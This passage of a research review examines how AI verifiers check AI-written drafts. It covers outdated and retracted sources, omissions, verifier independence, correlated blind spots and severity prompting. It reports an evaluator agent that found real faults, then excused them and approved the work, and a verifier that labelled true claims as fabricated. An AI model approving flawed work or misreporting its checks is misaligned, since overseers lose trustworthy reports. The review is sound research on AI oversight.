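Waites describes what happened when the Perseverance Composition Engine wrote about itself. Six projects in a row, each a small writing or cataloguing job, received the verdict FABRICATED. The drafts mixed the engine's real features with ones it could have had but didn't, and presented one-time events as routine. Some of the real features were missing from the documentation, so the Corroborator had no evidence for them.

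One of the Corroborator's own objections went too far. A draft had described agents searching earlier work by its labels, and the Corroborator replied that "no tool exists" for this. Waites attributes the problem to missing documentation, and the paper elsewhere describes retrieving work this way. The Corroborator seems to have treated the lack of any mention of a tool as proof that none existed.

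Three further projects improved the documentation, which resolved the problem without changing the engine's design. One of them clarified that the engine enriches its document labels only when a user directs it to. Waites concludes that the Corroborator was right to reject the drafts, since nobody can verify an undocumented feature. That standard of evidence is reasonable, but a verifier relying on the documentation would also pass a claim about a nonexistent feature if someone had documented it by mistake.

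"Fabricated" is a poor label for a true claim that lacks a document, because it suggests that the claim was invented. A generator that receives this label may delete the claim when it would be better to look for evidence. The label also affects how people read the results. The paper's abstract says that the Corroborator "detected fabrication" in the 52 per cent of drafts that it rejected, though some of them may have contained nothing invented. In another job, a draft was also labelled FABRICATED even though it only pointed out that its source did not suit the task and asked for clarification.

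Two verdicts may be enough for a gate, since it can only pass a draft or hold it back, and a missing document is reason enough to hold it back. But the verdict "unsubstantiated" would do that without the accusation. The labels on individual claims can be more specific, like the three that Huang and colleagues use. AVeriTeC, a set of fact-checked claims from 2023, has a fourth label, for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. More labels help only if the verifier uses them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges use this fourth label too rarely, choosing a side even when they are allowed to record a conflict.

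### Outdated and retracted sources

A genuine, official source can be out of date. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent that required courts to defer to federal agencies. A legal guide from 2023 would still support the claim that courts must defer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They asked models about these reversals with and without an outdated document, and counted how often the document turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

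GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document. The open models in the study followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so they could use evidence, but they used it whether or not it still applied.

When the researchers told the models to follow the document, the share of correct answers it overturned rose from 30 to 66 per cent for a Llama model and from 37 to 75 per cent for a Qwen model. A verifier works under a similar instruction to judge the draft by its sources, not by what it remembers. This protects against invented claims, but it probably also stops the verifier from using newer knowledge to question an old source.

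Putting dates on the sources does not solve the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, and the answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. A writing system should therefore record when a source was published and, if known, when it stopped being valid.

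Retracted articles cause a similar problem because a saved copy may not show that the journal has withdrawn the article. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82 to 88 per cent of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted.

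Tools with web access did better but were still unreliable. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025, using five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. The three tools marketed specifically for research did not manage this for any article, possibly because some rely on databases that are not updated often.

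A model that is better at finding sources can also rely more often on retracted ones. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted article about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o was the best of three models at identifying the article behind a question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work, compared with one for DeepSeek. These models are old by now, but a system doesn't need to depend on a model's judgement to catch retractions, because an ordinary program can look up every cited article in a retraction database before the verifier starts reading.

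### Disputed and selectively chosen sources

Sources can also disagree. A verifier that stops at the first supporting passage will pass a claim that other documents contradict. *CoVer* (2026) calls disagreement between sources evidence-level conflict and distinguishes it from cases where the parts of one claim receive opposing verdicts. Reading more will reveal a conflict but may not resolve it. That can take a new experiment, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge their verifier can't run. If the conflict remains unresolved, the draft should report it.

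If the generator has picked documents from only one side, every citation in its report may be correct, and the verifier may find nothing wrong. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) explains how this can happen without any intention to mislead. An agent's early findings influence its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops, so it reads a slanted sample.

Models also tend to choose the same papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random panels of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite up to ten from each panel. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, changed the years and hid the journals and citation counts. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of the citations, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected if the models had no preferences.

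Some papers may deserve more citations, so the concentration is not necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that models from different companies agreed with one another almost as much as models from the same company did. Adding a second company's model to the search may therefore bring in fewer new sources than a developer would expect.

### Sources written by AI

Language models write a growing share of the sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a detector, which classified about 16 per cent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. In a preliminary test on sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, the detector missed about three in ten articles, so the true figures may be higher.

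AI-written pages aren't always wrong, but they may have no one maintaining them. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, gives the encyclopedia written by Musk's Grok model some credit for finding obscure details, despite its many errors. In August 2026, Techdirt quoted an investigation by the legal publication Lawfare, which found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April. In June, its page on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock market flotation, although several users had suggested adding it.

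AI-written sources can also make a claim look independently confirmed when it isn't. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as earlier evidence, and the repeated claim then counts as confirmation. A verifier that counts supporting documents would rate the claim as more certain at each step, even though there was only ever one piece of evidence.

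The Perseverance Composition Engine could produce a small version of this loop. Its users can promote a finished document to CANDIDATE status, which makes it a source for later projects. If the Corroborator missed an error in that document, it would find support there when a later draft repeated the error. The loop would break if the engine recorded which sources it wrote and made the Corroborator trace their claims back to outside documents.

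### Should the verifier search beyond the cited sources?

Huang and colleagues' verifier searches the wider literature because, they argue, checking each claim against its own citation is not enough. Such a check skips the many claims in a research report that have no citation, often because they combine several documents. It also treats support from one paper as support from the whole field, even though that paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

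The main objection is that a wider search brings in weaker sources. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 97.1 per cent of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, and most websites in the audit were cited only once or twice. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that AI search tools often cite platforms where anyone with an ordinary account can publish, and that material posted there can reach the tools' answers.

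Some of that material may be deliberately false. In simulations in *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025), 19 models relayed most of the misleading documents they came across. When the models also received a sentence refuting the document and a critical assessment of its publisher, all but one relayed a tenth or less. Schlichtkrull supplied this evidence, but a verifier in use would have to find it, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller.

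One response is to rank sources by credibility. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model to prefer official bodies, peer-reviewed journals and major news organisations over blogs and social media. This should remove a lot of poor material, but it does nothing about the problems described above, because the outdated documents that misled GPT-5.5 were based on official sources and the retracted articles had been published in journals.

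The two searches would probably work better if they served different purposes. The verifier first checks whether the cited source supports the claim. If it doesn't, the claim fails, even if a page elsewhere supports it. The verifier then searches more widely for evidence against the claim, including later corrections. A weak source found this way can prompt a closer look but shouldn't decide the verdict. An uncited claim would go back to the generator for a source. This keeps most of what Huang and colleagues want from a wider search while giving unreliable pages less influence, but it takes more work than a single check, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly.

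### What the draft leaves out

A draft can mislead even when every claim in it is supported and true. The corrected sentence about the library, that visits rose by 6,000 in the year Sunday opening began, is accurate. But if the annual report also mentions that a neighbouring library closed for repairs that year, many readers who aren't told about the closure will still give Sunday opening the credit. A claim-by-claim check would miss this omission because it starts from the sentences in the draft, and none of them mentions the closure. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies the same problem in news previews that are factually correct but mislead by omitting something important from the full story.

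Asking the verifier whether anything is missing does not help much. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and had a model judge score the notes against the consultation transcript. They then measured how often the flawed copy scored lower than the original, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

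The best of these judges was explicitly instructed to check for completeness, and its score was the average of eight attempts. Given a single note, as it would be in practice, it flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones, which is little better than chance. Rewording the instructions made the judge stricter or more lenient, but no better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones.

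Fox and colleagues got better results by reversing the check, having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This gives the model specific facts to search for, unlike an open question about omissions. One version detected 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. Another, using a single request, detected 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both still missed most omissions, and had particular trouble when a related statement elsewhere in the note repeated the missing fact.

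The original judges ran without reasoning to keep costs realistic. One from a different model family did somewhat better, so the exact rates may not apply to other models. The method is also harder to apply to reports. A medical note should contain most of the important facts from one conversation, but a report may draw on hundreds of pages and has to leave out most of what they contain. The verifier would need a list of the facts that could change a reader's conclusion, and models don't naturally agree on which facts those are. When two leading models graded the importance of medical details, their agreement was barely above chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A different pair given written criteria reached 0.66.

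In the Perseverance Composition Engine, this task would have to go to the Corroborator, because the Critic judges completeness without seeing the sources.

### Testing for missing counter-evidence

Sometimes the missing fact is not in the draft's sources either. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) tries to recover such facts by comparing a news article with other coverage of the same events and writing out what the article lacks. But an omission doesn't show that an article is deceptive. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight types of omission and found that one, leaving out the complexity of an issue, was more common in real news than in misinformation.

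For questions with two sides, a simple test is whether the answer includes both. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and counted the answer as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against. By this measure, 54.7 per cent of the answers to debate questions from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8 per cent of those from Copilot's equivalent. A writing system could run this test with little computation, but one perfunctory objection is enough to pass it, and an answer can fail simply because the evidence favours one side.

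*Search Shapes Conclusions* proposes a more exact test that compares the documents an agent read with all the candidates it could have read. A model predicts which way each candidate's evidence points. The method then corrects for the agent's selective reading by using the recorded probability of it choosing each document, much as a pollster adjusts for groups that seldom answer. On questions from medical reviews, the corrected estimate was 9.2 per cent closer to the average of all the candidates than a simple average of the documents read. On the records of a public research agent, it was 60.1 per cent closer. A large gap between what the agent read and what was available would be a good reason to send a draft back, even if every citation was sound.

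This test cannot correct a bias in the candidate documents. *Dead Science Walking* gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for a while. Early studies supported it, but later attempts to repeat them failed. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could write a plausible proposal based on the idea, and an automated evaluator could reward the proposal for its citations. A verifier can guard against this by searching for failed replications, but it cannot find negative results that nobody published.

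## How separate from the generator must the verifier be?

A verifier can be separate from the generator in four ways, each of which removes a different cause of error. It can work in a fresh context, meaning a new session that contains the draft but not the conversation that produced it. It can have a different role, checking claims rather than writing. It can be a different model. And it can use evidence that the generator did not select.

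Waites credits the Corroborator with an "information advantage". It has one over the Critic, which can't open the sources, but not over the Composer, because the engine gives both agents the same function for opening source documents. The Corroborator's only advantages over the Composer are a fresh look at the draft and no stake in it.

| Separation | Does the Corroborator have it in relation to the Composer? |
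|---|---|
| Fresh context | Probably, though Waites spells this out only for the Critic |
| Different role | Yes. It checks claims and does not write |
| Different model | Not beyond one family, Claude 4.5 |
| Evidence the generator did not select | In part. It opens the files itself, but both agents read the same ones |

A fresh look may be enough to catch a claim that goes beyond the sources, such as the one about Sunday opening. But neither agent can find a fact in documents that omit it.

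### A fresh context

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun tested how much a fresh context helps by itself. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks) and plant five errors in each, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed the pieces in four ways, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
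|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, draft and the user's request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, but it beat a single review there by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. It found slightly fewer of the planted errors than the single review and scored higher only because it reported fewer other problems. Some of those other problems may have been real, since nobody searched the drafts for errors beyond the planted ones.

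Song published these figures as a correction, after leaving out the run of uncertain origin. Including that run would have made the lead over a single review statistically significant, so the conclusion depends on leaving it out. The fresh session's F1 also varied a good deal, from 37.2 per cent in the first run to 25.0 and 23.7 per cent in the other two. Its reviews were in English, while the original session's were in Korean, which may have affected both the reviewing and the matching.

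None of these reviewers had access to sources. They could notice when a tutorial contradicted itself, but they had to judge a suspicious figure from memory, so the result may not apply to a verifier that can look the figure up.

The benefit is smaller than the work on self-attribution bias suggests. This may be because the model in those experiments rated a single piece of work, whereas Song asked it to find the errors. A new session may make a model judge the faults it notices more harshly without helping it notice more of them. Still, a new session takes little compute, because the model reads only the draft and not a conversation that may be ten times as long.

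A fresh context can't remove a weakness in the model itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers, some its own and some from the other five, in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily than the others', even after the researchers accounted for some models being more lenient and some errors more convincing.

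The difference, expressed as an odds ratio, ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts half of other models' comparable errors, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70 per cent of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90 per cent. Larger models working with text may show a weaker effect, but the experiment shows that a model can favour its own errors without seeing the earlier conversation or the author's name.

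### A different role

*MARCH* (2026) describes a system that gives one model three roles. A Solver answers a question from a set of documents. A Proposer splits the answer into claims and turns them into questions. A Checker answers these from the same documents without seeing what the Solver wrote, and the system compares the two sets of answers. For the library draft, the Checker might receive the question "By how much did visits rise in 2024?" and work out 15 per cent from the documents.

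This arrangement stops the Checker from just agreeing with the draft, but a badly written question can repeat the draft's error. For example, "How many extra visits did Sunday opening bring in?" assumes that Sunday opening brought in some. The Checker could look at the two totals, answer 6,000, and appear to confirm the claim.

Hiding a model's earlier answer doesn't guarantee a different one. When Jin and colleagues had their models answer questions about medical images again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer matched or was compatible with the error in 79 per cent of cases. Models may repeat fewer errors with documents, since a figure on a page is easier to read than a shadow on a scan.

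A verifier seems to work better when it has a narrower task than when it repeats the generator's work. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system of agents for complex work that keeps its reviewers in separate contexts, because a verifier that inherits the generator's whole history "is easily anchored by the same assumptions". Separation is not enough, according to the paper, because a verifier of similar ability that solves the whole problem again may only add a second set of errors. Each verifier therefore receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement it has to meet.

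Jin and colleagues tested a version of this idea. When a model had accepted an answer but gave a different one when answering blind, they reduced the disagreement to a single visible difference and had a fresh session report only on that. The procedure caught 23.9 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12.1 per cent of the correctly accepted ones. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong. If 30 of 100 are wrong, the check removes about 7 errors and rejects about 8 correct answers.

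Song's manuscript for *Cross-Context Review* is a small example of how much the assigned task matters. A fresh session reviewed a draft and found 15 errors, mostly in its numbers and structure, but did not question the reference list. A later session, assigned to verify the references, found the wrong and invented author names.

### A different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by other models on a large scale. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of a verifier as

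verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a generator is right 60 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain from verification is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when the verifier came from a different family. The more alike two models' answers were, the less one gained from being checked by the other. More capable models tended to be less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking other families' work.

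Part of the explanation is harmless, because the models had often checked their work before anyone asked, so another round had less to add. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 per cent of their answers, respectively. The problems the models were given included no source documents, so it remains unclear how much a verifier from a different family helps once it can read the evidence.

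A different model is not automatically a better checker, because the strength of both models matters too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so GPT-5 was better at finding its own errors than Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three verifiers, made the errors that were easiest to catch and had trouble finding those of the stronger models.

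*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested reviewers from other developers on the same 30 pieces and 150 planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Using another developer's model as a reviewer was already becoming more common. OpenAI offers a plug-in that lets people working in Anthropic's Claude Code have OpenAI's Codex review their work.

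GPT-5.4, given only the draft, had an F1 of 32.1 per cent, not significantly higher than the 28.6 per cent for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0 per cent, about the same as Claude reviewing in its original session, so an outside reviewer much weaker than the generator may bring no benefit.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent), while two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 (42.7 per cent). Song could rule out chance for this difference, but not for the difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where every review ran properly, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The mixed pair may therefore have done well because it included a stronger reviewer, rather than because its reviewers were different.

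The overlap between reviews suggests that changing the model had somewhat more influence on which errors were noticed than opening a new session, which seems to have had little. Song measured overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. It averaged 52.2 per cent for two fresh Claude sessions, 59.9 per cent for a fresh Claude session and one in the original conversation, and 46.1 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.4.

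But the two models were far from independent. In the pair that found 85 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their successes had been independent, they would have had only about 24 in common (56 × 64 ÷ 150) and found about 96 between them. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

Outside reviewers did best on the tutorials, the pieces most like a written report, where every one of them scored higher than every form of review by Claude (30.1 to 42.1 per cent against 17.4 to 24.5). On code, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than all of them. Song did not test these differences for significance.

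The outside models also raised false alarms. A rough keyword count attributed 187 of their 1,995 unmatched findings to the reviewer's knowledge or gaps in it, and most of those were claims that one of the generator's features or tools did not exist. Source access should prevent many of these mistakes, because the verifier could check the product's documentation.

A weakness of the study is that GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer key. It ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the answer key in any of its findings, but that doesn't rule out access.

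### Shared blind spots

Two models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

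More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. With accuracy and the other measured factors held constant, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the smaller of the two leaderboards and 6.6 on the larger. A developer who switches to another company's best model may therefore gain less independence than expected.

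When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's in the same study, the judge accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, sometimes most for models from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a similarity measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, it found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

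More recent evidence supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The models in these studies answered multiple-choice questions or made forecasts, rather than checking sentences against a source document. Access to the source should help most when the models lack the same fact, since the document supplies it. It will help less when they misread in the same way, such as by taking a passage on the right topic as proof of a claim.

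Repeating the work with one model exposes even less. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each, with the source files available. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of the points that an answer had to contain, such as a figure or a conclusion, and were wrong on 34 per cent of them.

Some arithmetic shows why shared errors matter so much for a gate. Let p be the share of claims in a draft that are wrong, m the share of ordinary errors that the verifier misses, and s the share of errors that lie in a blind spot common to generator and verifier, where the verifier misses everything. Then

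share of claims that are wrong and get through = p × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Suppose that 10 per cent of claims are wrong and the verifier misses 18 per cent of ordinary errors, about the rate estimated for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. If the generator and verifier share no blind spot, the verifier misses errors in 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8 per cent of all claims. If half of the errors lie in a shared blind spot, where the verifier misses every error, the figure rises to 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 5.9 per cent, more than three times as high.

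The table adds to the example a second check of everything that passed the first. Every verifier misses 18 per cent of the errors outside its blind spot, and those misses are independent.

| Checks | Wrong claims that get through, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One verifier with no blind spot in common with the generator | 1.8% |
| One verifier that shares the generator's blind spot on half of the errors | 5.9% |
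| The same verifier, run twice | 5.2% |
| That verifier, then a model that shares half of the blind spot | 3.1% |
| That verifier, then a model that shares none of it | 1.1% |

Running the same verifier again removes hardly any more errors, because it can't detect most of those that remain. The less of this blind spot a different model shares, the more it helps. The figure of one half is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the actual value for a writing system. A verifier's published miss rate doesn't provide it either if other models wrote the test claims or researchers planted the errors, because such a test contains few of the mistakes that the verifier's own model would make.

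### Evidence the generator did not select

A verifier can also miss an error when it relies on the same flawed evidence as the generator. Suppose a user asks a research assistant how many documents in an archive date from 1920. The archive has 4,772, but the search tool returns at most 20 at a time and begins its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant replies that there are 20. A verifier that checks this reply only against the tool's output will not detect the error.

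Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this fault and others like it in a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. To measure their effect, Jeffries wrote false answers like the one about 1920 and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged every answer twice, once beside the incomplete output and once beside a version that stated what was missing. For three of the four kinds of omission, the models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete output and rejected it all 90 times with the complete one. For the fourth kind, in which one sort of identification number looked like another, acceptance fell only from 60 to 47 per cent.

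Only the evidence changed between the two judgements, so it must explain the reversal. Jeffries also took 46 false answers that assistants had actually written and gave each to two verifiers from other companies. This table shows the share of judgements that accepted the false answer.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
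| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Using another company's model as the verifier didn't help when it saw only what the assistant had seen. Giving the verifier the missing facts solved the problem completely only when the question it was asked allowed it to use them. A verifier asked whether the tool output supports an answer can reasonably ignore other facts.

Jeffries gave the verifiers the missing facts, but a deployed verifier would have to find them itself. If it searches the archive with the same tool as the assistant, it will get the same "Found 20 document(s)" message. A verifier with source access is therefore less independent than it seems when both agents reach the sources through the same faulty software.

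Some systems only partly separate the verifier's evidence from the generator. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an agent submits each claim with the location of its evidence. A program fetches the content from the original source and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve anything. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the content. This prevents the agent from misquoting a source, and the check would have exposed KPMG's press release from 2019. But the agent still chooses the location, so it can point to a passage that supports the claim and leave out a correction on the next page.

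A verifier can be less accurate when it has to find all the evidence itself. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had one small open model check 293 claims under two conditions. In one, it searched small collections built from evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. In the other, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or a full archive of web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections, and more elaborate search procedures did not restore it.

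The annotators had picked out evidence that settled the claims, which is more than one can expect of a generator, so the gap exaggerates what a verifier would lose by ignoring the generator's citations. The gap still supports opening the cited passage first and searching more widely afterwards. In the small collections, the system also wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were plainly true or false, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it reached a verdict, but the program's validation rules overruled it.

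Zhang and colleagues come nearest to isolating the effect of source access while holding the model fixed. In their experiment, a verifier chose the best of ten attempts at a task, all made by the same model. One version of the verifier only read the attempts. Another had the same judging task but could also open and search the source files and run code. The scores are averages over five sets of office and programming tasks.

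| How the model chose among its ten attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (average attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Read the attempts only | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Read the attempts and used the source files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Compared the attempts in pairs, without the files | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Used the files with VeriHarness's procedure and checklists | 51.6 | 53.7 |

Access to the files added a modest 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude, and comparing the attempts in pairs without any files did almost as well. The larger improvement came when the verifier also had a procedure for deciding what to check and a library of common faults. The verifier with file access could also run code, so the files may not account for all of the improvement. The scores also measure the quality of the chosen attempt, not how many unsupported claims the verifier caught.

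Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare one model's misses and false alarms when it checks the same drafts with and without the source documents. Without that test, we can only infer the value of source access for a system like the Perseverance Composition Engine. The inference is reasonable for invented references and misquoted figures, but weaker for mistakes of interpretation.

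Zhang and colleagues also looked at how errors survived when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed and the verifier had the files. In about 70 per cent of these cases, the verifier had checked an intermediate result, found it correct and stopped before reaching the later step that contained the error. When the researchers let the model revise its own checklists after seeing such failures, in two separate trials it added a rule that a recalculation matching the attempts does not count as confirmation.

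## Does it help to make the verifier adversarial?

A verifier can stop looking for errors too soon, as Claude Opus 4.8 did after confirming an intermediate result. Developers often respond by making the verifier adversarial. They may instruct it to be severe, train it with rewards for finding faults, or have two models debate in front of a judge. Severe instructions and rewards can help the verifier catch more errors, but they also tend to produce more false alarms. Debate helps most when the judge cannot read the sources, so it adds less for a verifier that can.

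### Telling the verifier to be severe

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system of Claude agents that builds web applications. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. If the work falls below a fixed threshold on any criterion, the evaluator sends it back with a list of faults.

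Separating the evaluator from the generator did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to prevent them. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable, though it still missed bugs in less accessible features. The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work.

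The evaluator found faults but then excused them when giving its verdict. A writing system can limit this leniency by having ordinary software fail any draft in which the verifier has marked a claim as unsupported. The verifier could still be too lenient when marking a claim, but it could no longer mark one as unsupported and approve the draft.

When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program, for instance, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

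This evidence comes from one engineer's report on building software, without a controlled comparison. In one example, the full system produced a playable game and a single agent did not. But the full system cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner, so the evaluator may not explain the difference. The engineer also tuned the evaluator to match their own judgement, which may not always have been right.

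Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, ran a small controlled test of severity. A backtest applies a trading strategy to past market data, and a careless or dishonest one may let the strategy use future prices. The researchers paired 48 flawed backtests with 48 clean versions and had DeepSeek V4 Flash review the code. In one comparison, they changed only the role the instructions gave the model.

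| Role | Flawed backtests caught | Clean backtests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Quantitative reviewer | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Sceptical reviewer | 48 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Risk manager | 46 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

The auditor caught every flaw, so the sceptic could not have caught more. The test can therefore show whether suspicion leads to more false alarms, but not whether it would help catch flaws in harder material. The difference between five false alarms and none could be due to chance, although the two more suspicious roles together produced 11 of the 12 false alarms.

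Better information made a much larger difference than the role. Without a list of possible flaws, the model caught 35 of the 48 flawed programs but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones. With the list, it caught all 48 flawed programs and flagged 10 clean ones. When the instructions also said that clean backtests were common, it still caught every flawed program and flagged no clean ones. Similarly, defining what counts as unsupported and mentioning that most claims are probably fine seems more promising for a document verifier than telling it to be ruthless. But the effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o mini flagged 38 clean programs under the same instructions.

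Instructions can also make a reviewer stricter without asking for severity. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking for explanations and fixes could reduce the number of faulty programs a model accepted, but made it reject more correct ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the comparison with six reviewers and again found fewer false alarms when they were asked only for a verdict. In a writing system, the generator needs explanations to make repairs, but the system could ask for the verdict first and request an explanation only for the claims that fail.

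Repeating the review was a weak safeguard. The replication sampled a second review for each of 167 rejections of correct programs, and only 28 became acceptances. If the errors had been independent, a second review would have reversed most of them.

### Rewarding it for finding faults

Training can build in what instructions only request. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code, is the main early example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

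1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and recorded what was wrong. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, whether it invented others, and how useful it was overall.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these ratings.
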